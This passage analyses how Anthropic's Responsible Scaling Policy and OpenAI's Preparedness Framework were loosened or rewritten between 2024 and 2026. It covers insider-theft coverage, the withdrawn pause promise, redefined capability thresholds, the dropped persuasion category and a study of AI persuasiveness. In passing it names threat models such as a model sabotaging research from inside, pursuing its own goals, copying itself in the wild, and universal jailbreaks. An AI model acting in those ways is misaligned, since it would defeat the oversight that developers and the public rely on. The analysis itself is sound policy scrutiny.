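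Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill. The term covers anyone with "persistent access" to systems that process model weights, and anyone who "can request time-limited access" to them. An employee with neither kind of access is a basic insider, even if they are a skilled hacker.

| Possible thief | October 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Activist hackers, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies | Covered | Covered |
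| State hackers using broad, untargeted methods | Covered | Covered |
| Employee with no access to systems that process weights | Covered | Covered |
| Employee who has such access or can request it | Covered in most cases | Not covered |
| Employee working for a foreign state, not highly sophisticated | Unclear | Not covered |
| Employee working for a foreign state, highly sophisticated | Not covered | Not covered |
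| State hackers who target Anthropic specifically, and about ten private groups with similar resources | Not covered | Not covered |

The change for employees working for foreign states is smaller than it seems, because the main text of version 2.0 already excluded states that targeted Anthropic by compromising its staff. That text was hard to reconcile with a footnote that excluded only the most sophisticated cases. The important change concerns ordinary employees with access who decide to steal a model for money, for a rival or because of their beliefs.

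Anthropic's reasons concerned the two dangers that call for ASL-3 security. A model that helps amateurs make biological or chemical weapons is dangerous mainly if large numbers of people can use it without safeguards. The company thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the filters on almost any request, than through theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal the weights. With a model that can automate a junior researcher's job, the company worried mainly that the model would sabotage its work from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal it.

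The argument about weapons has some force, because a jailbreak can spread online in an afternoon. But one thief who publishes the weights also gives many people an unguarded model, and Anthropic can't patch a stolen copy as it can a jailbreak. Also, if theft hardly mattered at this level, Anthropic would not have needed to protect the weights against criminal gangs either, yet the policy still required it to be "highly protected" against them.

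The argument about automated research is weaker, because a competitor or a hostile government would have an obvious use for a stolen model that can do AI research. Anthropic had recognised this in 2023, when it suggested that a model might belong at ASL-4 if its weights would be a massive boost to a malicious AI programme. Theft had become a more pressing concern with version 2.1, of March 2025. In version 2.0 the company had expected an automated researcher to need security against states, but version 2.1 treated dramatic acceleration separately and required only the ASL-3 standard for an automated researcher.

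Employees with access may still have faced controls despite being excluded from the standard. In October 2024, Anthropic had published non-binding plans to replace permanent high-level access to the weights with temporary access, which staff would get after giving a justification and obtaining a colleague's approval. The company may well have carried these plans out. But under the new footnote, everyone who could ask for temporary access counted as a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic no longer had to show that the controls would stop them. The NRC, by contrast, kept the violent insider in its design basis threat in 2003 despite the industry's objections.

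### Greenblatt's objection

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. The next day Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected publicly that the company had quietly lowered the ASL-3 requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them.

He doubted that the change was small, because nobody outside Anthropic knew what counted as a system that processes weights. If the phrase covered every way of working with a model except through a tightly restricted interface, a large share of the technical staff might have access. In his best argument, he questioned whether the company could be well protected against organised criminals without being protected against its own employees, since criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. The standard covers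 a gang using a stolen account but not the account's owner doing the same thing, even though the defences against the two overlap heavily. The overlap isn't complete, because the owner can pass a fingerprint check and knows what a plausible request looks like.

Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had broken its policy for a time. Once the company decided it could not rule out that a model needed ASL-3, it had to apply the safeguards or use equally strong temporary measures. If its security met the new standard but not the old one, it may have violated the policy between that decision and 14 May. He also listed innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that were too expensive to keep or an unusually late security review that found a problem. He didn't think weaker security for Claude Opus 4 was a grave danger in itself, and he considered most other developers' policies worse.

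Anthropic called version 2.2 "a minor revision" in its log, which gave readers little reason to look closely. But it published the old and new wording together with its reasons, so anyone who checked the page could find the change. It is therefore only partly fair to say that Anthropic made the change "quietly".

Whether the change was minor depends largely on how many people it affects. Suppose one in 10,000 people with access would steal the weights in a given year. The chance of a theft is then about 0.2% a year if 20 people have access, and nearly 4% if 400 do. Anthropic relied on the number being "relatively small". It could support its case, without helping a thief much, by publishing a rough percentage of employees affected and a definition of the systems involved.

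Even if the percentage were very small, outsiders could not judge the accusation that Anthropic changed the standard in order to pass without knowing when the company decided that it could not rule out ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, and whether its security met the old standard on that day. Written records should contain some of this information. The policy required Anthropic to share any plan for temporary measures with its board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults on changes to the policy. Anthropic also had to document how it met the security standard and commission a yearly outside review of whether it had followed its own procedures. A reviewer with access to these records could probably settle the matter in a day.

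Without them, the timing is fairly strong evidence that the approaching release prompted the revision, but much weaker evidence that the revision was wrong. A company preparing to apply a standard for the first time reads it more carefully and may find requirements that make little sense. But like the Energy Department in 2005, Anthropic had more reason to look for requirements that were too strict than for ones that were too lax, and version 2.2 only loosened the standard.

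### Precautionary activation

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It did not claim that the model had crossed it. The activation followed from the rule introduced in 2024. Anthropic had anticipated in a footnote that for a "substantial period" it might be unable to exclude the risk even though its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold. It also had to check that a model placed under ASL-3 did not need the stronger safeguards of ASL-4.

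This partly answers Greenblatt, since the weaker insider rule may have applied at first to a model that did not need ASL-3. But the rule would also apply to later models that clearly needed it. As he pointed out, ASL-3 security has to be good enough for every model up to the point where ASL-4 begins, which for AI research was a doubling of the pace of progress.

Version 2.2 had no specific procedure for withdrawing a precautionary safeguard that later turned out to be unnecessary. Anthropic promised to review and reapprove the ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, but to confirm that they were suitable and working, not to ask whether the model still needed them. Anthropic could retest existing models, and a convincing case that Claude Opus 4 was well below the threshold would presumably have allowed the model to return to ASL-2. Version 2.2 no longer included the explicit 2023 provision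 for moving a model down after defences improved.

Such a withdrawal would not be a loosening as defined here, because it would change only the finding about the model, not the rule. It would need evidence from tests of the model with its safeguards switched off. The case for withdrawal would get harder to make over time, because Anthropic had to allow for better prompting and other techniques that get more capability out of an existing model, while the baseline stayed fixed at the online resources of 2023.

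There is no public sign that Anthropic has withdrawn the safeguards from Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's log records no withdrawal up to May 2026, but this is weak evidence that they remain in place, because the log doesn't record their activation either. The company rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers the safety levels in an appendix.

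## Anthropic's rewritten policy of 2026

For almost two and a half years, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop if its safeguards weren't ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic withdrew that promise in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. It now has to delay a model only in a few situations that depend on its competitors, and it has turned its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Unlike the insider footnote of May 2025, which weakened one requirement, the rewrite changed what Anthropic must do when it cannot meet a requirement.

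### One company's plans and the industry's

Version 3.0 covers four dangers. For each, Anthropic sets out what it will do regardless of what its rivals do, and what it thinks every leading developer would have to do to keep the risk low.

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep the ASL-3 safeguards or better ones | A strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes a catastrophe significantly more likely |
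| A model helps expert teams make novel weapons | Extend the ASL-3 safeguards to more uses, and advise governments on detection | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security at about RAND's level SL4 |
| An AI system that people rely on heavily sabotages their work | Describe its models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | A strong argument that the system will not raise the odds of a later catastrophe |
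| A model automates the work of large, top-tier research teams | Research extreme security, log all critical development work, test models for dangerous goals, publish the findings | Strong arguments that cover attackers backed by leading states, the AI itself, and malicious staff up to the chief executive |

SL4 comes from a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on model theft. It means roughly that state hackers would struggle to steal the model.

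Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. It gave up future protection, much as the US Energy Department did in 2005 when it cut a requirement that its sites had until 2008 to meet. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if its rivals didn't match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will add to them only if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

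The rewrite also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy's scope. Williams and Freund found no explanation for this and guessed that Anthropic had come to think a model was unlikely to help anyone cause a catastrophe with such weapons. That judgment may well be right, since a model can't supply plutonium, but it is a claim about the danger, and Anthropic could have stated it in a sentence.

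Anthropic also dropped the entry-level researcher threshold, two weeks after admitting on 10 February that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed it. If a model did cross it, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. The new threshold for automated research would be reached much later. The change removed fewer requirements than the timing suggests, because ASL-3 security was already in place and Anthropic had already promised a report on sabotage risk for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. But Anthropic could meet that promise with a report that found the risk to be high, whereas in the affirmative case it had to explain how it had reduced the risk.

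### The remaining promises to delay

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it must make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It has to wait until it can make that argument, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. And if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, it must match their level of safety or wait until it does. (It also promises a "significant effort" to copy any better safeguard that a competitor has introduced at similar cost, but not necessarily to delay for it.)

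A single careless rival close behind Anthropic is enough to release it from both promises. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and three close rivals, two of them careful and one careless. Anthropic doesn't have to wait, because it has no significant lead, and it doesn't have to match the careful rivals, because the careless one cannot show that its model is safe.

Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough about its competitors to tell whether either situation applies. Under the new policy, this uncertainty can also release the company from its duty to wait, whereas since 2024 it had been obliged to add safeguards when it was unsure of a model's abilities.

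Both promises depend on the definition of "highly capable", which in version 3.0 meant able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. A model could help an expert team design a new pathogen without meeting this definition, and then neither promise would apply. Anthropic would still have to provide the ASL-3 safeguards, but Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it failed to deliver the safeguards it promised unconditionally.

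### Reports, goals and outside reviewers

In exchange, Anthropic promised to tell the public more. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report covering its public models and any internal model that poses significant further risks. In the report, it must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, it must say so, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, which must also describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This preserves the best part of the 2024 footnote on competitors.

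The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic promises to "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. The rule is sensible, but the policy rewrite that introduced it also lowered Anthropic's ambitions, partly because the company didn't think it could achieve them alone. By 2 April, Anthropic had met two of the goals by launching its research projects on extreme security and finishing an internal report on data retention. Both were easier than some of the others, such as finding more ways round its safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme do.

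Anthropic must get an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties there, sees almost everything, and publishes its findings. GAO's auditors had comparable access to the Energy Department's secret policies, but the department did not choose them. Williams and Freund object that for now Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". The company replies that no well-established organisations do this kind of review. Williams and Freund answer that a commitment to work with such organisations would help create them, which seems right. Anthropic was at least running pilots when it published the policy.

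Later versions weakened some safeguards and strengthened others. Version 3.1, of 2 April, no longer required internal reviewers separate from the people who draft the report. Version 3.2, later the same month, let the Trust demand an outside review and veto the choice of reviewer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires that at least 200 employees see the complete report, whereas in February the company had promised it to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic had presented those readers as a check on excessive secrecy, and 200 people are still a fairly good one. The company now also has to disclose every redaction in the public version.

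### Ambiguous tests and unattainable security

Anthropic gave its reasons in an announcement on the day the policy took effect. It had expected the thresholds to signal danger clearly, at which point it would strengthen its own safeguards and show governments and rivals why they should do the same. But the tests were inconclusive. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. A laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

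This reason is about measurement. A better measure that suggested less danger would normally justify loosening the policy, but Anthropic had only a poor measure and nothing to replace it with. In May 2025 it had responded to the same ambiguity by activating the ASL-3 safeguards, which it says proved feasible at a reasonable cost. Ambiguity alone is a reason to keep a cautious rule. It counts against pausing only if the purpose of a pause is to persuade others, because a company that can't show its model is dangerous will struggle to convince anyone else to stop.

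Anthropic's next reason was that one company might be unable to build the safeguards that later models would need. It cited RAND's finding that SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. But SL5 is a harder standard than SL4, the one Anthropic gave up when it moved it into its recommendations. SL4 may also be out of reach for a company that wants to keep developing models quickly, but Anthropic did not estimate how long reaching it would take or what it would cost.

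The deeper problem with this argument is that a promise to pause until safeguards are ready is meant for the case in which they are not. If Anthropic could always build them in time, it would never have to pause. The infeasibility of building them in time therefore explains why the promise had become burdensome, but Anthropic needed a separate argument that keeping it would do little good.

Anthropic does deserve credit for not defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would meet them easily. It wrote that it could have done so, but that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It kept the strict standard as a recommendation and admitted that it might not meet it. The Energy Department, by contrast, had lowered the standard itself by assuming fewer attackers.

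Williams and Freund report a further reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The Energy Department had the same problem with its risk ratings. This reason doesn't fit any of the five usual grounds, because it concerns the honesty of the assessment rather than the danger, the cost or the rivals. It is a good reason to change something, but Anthropic could also have solved the problem by letting somebody else make the assessment. It recommends this for the industry, proposing that third parties judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Anthropic instead removed the consequence, which made an honest finding easier to declare but also less useful, since less now follows from it.

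### Whether pausing alone helps

Anthropic also argues that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that governments have acted slowly on AI safety and now prioritize growth and competitiveness, so it can't expect regulation to restrain its competitors.

To argue against pausing, Anthropic has to claim that its absence would make other companies more dangerous, because otherwise a pause would reduce the total risk even if Anthropic's share of it is small. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three rivals has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and Anthropic has a 1% chance, all independent. The total risk is about 6.8%, and it falls to about 5.9% if Anthropic pauses and nothing else changes. The pause would increase the total risk only if it raised each rival's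 risk to more than about 2.3%.

An increase that modest is plausible, because rivals might hire Anthropic's researchers, stop copying its safeguards or feel less pressure to have any. But rivals might instead slow down if the company ahead of them, or just behind them, were no longer racing. Williams and Freund think that a pause would have been a credible signal and might have prompted governments to tackle the collective problem. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable but defends releasing the model is unlikely to get the same attention. But if the evidence of danger is as ambiguous as Anthropic says, many people might see a pause as a false alarm and take the next warning less seriously.

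Nobody has good evidence on the size or even the direction of these effects. That is a fair reason not to promise a pause in every case, but a weaker reason to remove the promise altogether. The 2024 policy already had an exception for the situation Anthropic feared, and Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company acted on a forecast about its rivals, which may be correct, but it could have waited to see whether the forecast came true.

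Williams and Freund also argue that if only regulation can solve the collective problem, Anthropic should push for it harder than it does, though they recognise that the political climate makes this difficult. They suggest promises that the company could have kept whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before it releases any model above a certain level, so competition doesn't explain why Anthropic left these out.

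### People who relied on the promise

Some people took the promise to pause as binding and have lost trust in Anthropic's other commitments. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic gave them that impression and failed to correct it. People can rely on such a promise in ways they can't easily reverse. An engineer might have joined Anthropic instead of a rival because of it, and a legislator might have decided that a law requiring pauses was less urgent. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic did. They worry that some of these companies will now weaken theirs without offering anything like Risk Reports in return.

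The usual reply is that the promise was never unconditional, because the policy had contained a clause about competitors from the start. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, has called the withdrawn commitment "implied" but has also described its removal as the biggest change in the new policy. Williams and Freund note that others think the commitment was stronger than that. The wording of version 2.2 favours these critics. Anthropic called the policy a public commitment in its opening sentence and put the exception in a footnote, which covered only a particular event that had not happened. A careful reader could have expected Anthropic to invoke the exception one day, but had little reason to expect it to withdraw the rule before the exception applied.

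Williams and Freund were negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive after studying it more closely. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which in its own view would have left it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and later used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate its contribution to the risk. Or it could openly drop the promise and add other measures, as it did. They prefer this to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't follow in practice, partly because they had never thought the company was likely to pause.

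This is a reasonable defence of being honest, but it doesn't make up for the fact that people had relied on the promise. If Anthropic was never likely to pause, the people who trusted it had been mistaken for more than two years, and the company had benefited from their mistake. Anthropic could have reduced the harm by giving notice. Its policy took effect on the day it was announced, whereas the NRC gave the public about a month to comment on its proposed security rules before it could adopt them. A few months' warning would have been little burden to Anthropic, since by its own account it had not reached the levels at which the old promise would have required a pause.

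### Two readings of "doubling"

Anthropic made "highly capable" the condition for a delay and for a compulsory outside review, then redefined the term twice within five months. In version 3.0, it meant that a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this might mean either twice the progress or twice the researchers' productivity. Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that it meant twice the progress.

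In the company's own example, doubling researchers' productivity falls well short of the threshold. The example assumes that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms make it three times as effective, for a ninefold gain. Two such years multiply to 81, so a model reaches the threshold when one year brings an 81-fold gain. If AI tools double researchers' productivity, and this doubles the pace of work on algorithms, algorithms improve ninefold in a year while computing power still triples. The total gain is 27-fold, which used to take a year and a half.

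To reach 81, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year, which is three times the old pace. If researchers face diminishing returns, tripling their productivity won't be enough. If the pace rose only with the square root of productivity, for instance, they would have to become nine times as productive. A model would therefore meet the threshold sooner under the productivity reading, possibly much sooner. Anthropic chose the other reading, which delays the stronger requirements.

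This was probably the right reading of "AI progress", though. The phrase more naturally describes the output of research than the productivity of researchers, and before 2026 Anthropic had defined the same idea as a roughly thousandfold gain in effective compute within a year. The company called the change a clarification, which is mostly fair, but it also added an alternative that a model might reach sooner. The threshold now also counts as crossed if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, whether or not progress has sped up yet.

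In version 3.1, Anthropic also replaced its fixed baseline, the period 2018–2024, with the pace of progress it would expect without significant help from AI. Suppose the fastest sustained progress so far was ninefold a year, but people working without AI would now manage only threefold because the easy ideas have run out. If AI tools keep progress at ninefold a year, they have doubled the pace, since threefold yearly progress takes two years to reach ninefold, and the threshold would probably have been crossed.

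Anthropic ruled this out in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Progress must now be twice the rate expected without AI and also twice the fastest rate that Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without significant AI help. In the example, progress would have to reach 81-fold. The earlier wording required only that the trend "could lead" to still faster progress, while version 3.4 requires that this "seems likely". Both changes loosen the rule, because a model now has to contribute more before the same duties apply.

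Anthropic's reason is that it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. If AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere, it argues, progress may well continue at a steady pace. This reason concerns the danger, and Anthropic explained it in unusual detail. But in the example, AI already accounts for half of each year's progress, and the pace stays steady only while the slowdown offsets the gains from the tools. If the slowdown ended, progress could accelerate quickly, and the outside review would begin only after that. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and says in the policy that earlier, easier thresholds with milder duties might be sensible. Adding such a threshold would have been a good answer to this problem.

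### From helping experts to replacing them

In version 3.3 of the policy, dated 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed several parts of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The changes don't all move the threshold in the same direction.

| Part of the threshold | Before version 3.3 | Since version 3.3 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps attackers | Substitutes for a scarce, world-leading specialist | Reached later |
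| Which work it covers | Creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | The whole path from design to dissemination | Probably reached later |
| Who uses it | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team with, say, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Reached sooner |
| How much harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Reached sooner |

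Anthropic uses "scarce" to mean that perhaps a few hundred people in the world have the expertise. It makes the comparison with a team that has only 2023 AI models, a fixed baseline like the one it set in 2024.

On paper, each version covers some models that the other does not. A model that could replace the specialist for a weapon as deadly as COVID-19, but could not help with anything deadlier, would cross only the new threshold. The old threshold alone would cover a model that greatly sped up a team's work on a much deadlier weapon if the team still needed the specialist.

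The second kind of model is much easier to imagine. The skills needed for the two weapons overlap heavily, so a model that could replace one of the world's best specialists on the first would almost certainly be of significant help with the second, and would therefore already have crossed the old threshold. AI systems also usually become useful assistants in a field well before they can replace its leading experts. Version 3.3 therefore probably loosened the threshold in practice, even though Anthropic lowered the amount of harm required.

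The case isn't certain, because "significantly help" was vague. If Anthropic had always understood it to mean help that only a leading specialist could otherwise provide, the new wording changed little in that respect, and the lower level of harm would have made the threshold stricter. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by a service that tracks companies' terms, reports that Anthropic presented the change as a clarification. The only reason in Anthropic's log is that the new threshold would "better track the threat model of concern". To check that, outsiders would want to know whether the company had judged any model to be above one version of the threshold and below the other.

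A later threshold has smaller immediate consequences than it would have had in 2025, because Anthropic no longer promises security against states at this threshold. It promises to extend its existing safeguards to more uses of the model and to advise governments on detection. A later threshold delays those steps, and also delays when Anthropic must report whether it meets the SL4 security recommendation.

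### New models under the revised thresholds

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 two days after version 3.3 took effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concludes that the model did not advance beyond the most capable model the company already had. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, similarly argues that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. It also reports no new concerning signs in Opus 5's behaviour.

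This is an efficient way to apply a threshold, and the policy allows it, because Anthropic must produce a new analysis for a public release only if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. But any mistake about the first model carries over to the next, and a model can be weaker overall yet stronger in the capability that matters for the threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz offers some reassurance in *Claude Opus 5*, where he thought that Opus 5 fell short of the strongest models on hacking and biological threats in particular, partly because Anthropic had avoided training it in those areas.

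The comparison was not available for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model that Anthropic described as its most capable so far. Their *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, reports that the model had reached the threshold for known types of weapon but not the one for novel weapons, though Anthropic acknowledged some uncertainty about the latter. The company judged the risk from automated research to be low, and tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, were consistent with this.

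That uncertainty would have mattered more under the 2024 rule, which put the burden of proof on Anthropic. Since version 3.0, the company has had to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it *believes* a model has crossed a threshold. The standard of proof has therefore changed along with the thresholds, and a borderline model that might once have triggered stronger safeguards can now be treated as below the threshold.

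Version 3.4 appears to be the latest. It predates the September 2026 calls to slow AI development, but it allows Anthropic to heed them. Since version 3.1 in April, the policy has included a statement that the company may pause in situations where it has not promised to. In the current text, Anthropic also says it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Anthropic could always have paused voluntarily, so these statements give some indication of its intentions but do not restore the obligation it removed in February.

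## OpenAI's removed categories and its clause on competitors

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. The safety framework of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, still included an instruction to halt, and six months later OpenAI had a model at the level where that instruction applied. By then OpenAI had revised the framework once, in April 2025, when it stopped tracking persuasion as a danger and allowed itself to require weaker safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without proper protection.

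### From four risk levels to two

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It rated each model both with and without safeguards. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower.

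OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. OpenAI said it dropped "low" and "medium" because they played no part in running the framework. That is mostly fair, since the line between low and medium did not decide whether a model could be released. But outsiders lost some early warning because they could no longer see when a model moved from low to medium.

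OpenAI also changed how it decides whether safeguards are good enough. In 2023 it planned to rerun the danger tests on the model with its safeguards in place. In 2025 it called this approach flawed and switched to assessing each safeguard separately. The criticism is sound, because a model trained to refuse will do badly on a test of dangerous skills even if a clever user could get round the refusals. But the new method doesn't produce a rating with a pass mark, as the old one did. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on a forum, called the High standard "super vague" and said it was unclear how much assurance would be enough. SaferAI had made much the same complaint about Anthropic's 2024 policy.

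Some of the thresholds moved too, in both directions.

| Threshold | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software projects | Does so in many well-defended critical systems | Reached sooner |
| Weapons, High | Includes helping an expert develop a novel threat | Covers only helping novices make known threats | Reached later |
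| Weapons, Critical | Includes helping anyone at all make a known weapon | Covers only highly dangerous new threats and full automation | Reached later |
| AI research, Critical | Does AI research fully autonomously, such as finding a twofold gain in computing efficiency | Is a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Reached later |
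| Escaping or surviving and copying itself in the wild | Critical | No threshold | Removed |

The cybersecurity change mattered in September 2026, when OpenAI rated a model Critical and described it as able to break into many well-protected systems. Showing that the model could break into all software would have been much harder.

OpenAI moved self-copying into a new group of "research categories", dangers that it studies but has set no thresholds for. It said its account of how this danger might arise was not yet mature enough for formal tracking. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons there, on the grounds that a bomb-maker needs fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study the problem without classified information. The need for fissile material is evidence that the danger is smaller, but the need for classified information only means that OpenAI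 cannot measure it. OpenAI thought nuclear risks were probably much more severe than radiological ones. Anthropic apparently gave no explanation when it dropped nuclear and radiological weapons in 2026.

### The case for dropping persuasion

In 2023, OpenAI rated persuasion by comparing a model with people. A Medium model was about as persuasive as an ordinary opinion article or a conversation with a random person. A High model was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and OpenAI thought it could dramatically affect elections. A Critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, and OpenAI worried that a model could supply it for almost nothing.

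Since April 2025, OpenAI has tracked a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet these criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

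Fortune (2025) reported the objection that testing models for their ability to spread disinformation and undermine democracy had gone from mandatory to voluntary. It also noted that persuasive power is not necessarily dangerous, since researchers at Cornell and MIT had used chatbots to get people to question conspiracy theories. The testing did become voluntary, and although OpenAI's alternatives may catch much misuse, none would delay a release because a model had become too persuasive.

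*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) provides the best evidence on how persuasive the models are. It reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics. For the second experiment, 43 of the human debaters returned after two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

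| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of an online panel | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the topics and did about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
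| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of research in total, and 7 of practice | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

All the humans except the random panel members could win up to £1,000, and they earned more for each conversation the closer their results came to the AI's. Even so, none of the 275 people had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. In a later experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

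The AI's advantage came largely from speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI produced nearly 300 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This helps explain the result, but it's not very reassuring, because a political campaign has no reason to slow its chatbot down and could run a million conversations at the same time.

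These results make it hard to argue that the risk from AI persuasion is not new. In 2021 nobody could buy a debater of this quality for every voter. The results also show that researchers can measure persuasion fairly precisely. But OpenAI's criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and a change of opinion just after a short chat is far from a catastrophe. The measurements also depend on how researchers set up the experiment. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes conflicting findings on whether tailoring messages to people makes AI more persuasive.

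Persuasion most plausibly fails the severity test. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A manipulated election might cause neither and still be very serious and hard to undo. OpenAI could therefore remove persuasion because the damage was of a kind it doesn't count, without showing that models were less persuasive than it had feared. Its 2023 definition of catastrophe was similar, though, so persuasion had always fitted the framework awkwardly.

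Under the 2023 levels, the models in the study were clearly above the human examples of Medium, because they easily beat randomly chosen people. Whether they had reached High is unknown, since nobody has measured how persuasive a country-wide change agent is. They were well short of Critical, because about half of the people who opposed a policy beforehand still did not support it after talking to the AI. The share who did was 48%, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

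If OpenAI had kept the category, it would have had to argue publicly about the High level and say what safeguards would bring a model back down to Medium. It could also have made persuasion a research category, as it did with nuclear weapons. Research categories cover abilities that might cause or contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria, and persuasion seems to fit that description well. Deception and social engineering, which OpenAI counted as persuasion in 2023, now appear in the descriptions of other research categories. OpenAI removed the rest of the category entirely, which was harder to justify than removing its threshold.

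### The partial return of persuasion

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how the company complies with new laws. It covers four dangers, including "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference. It also has a much lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

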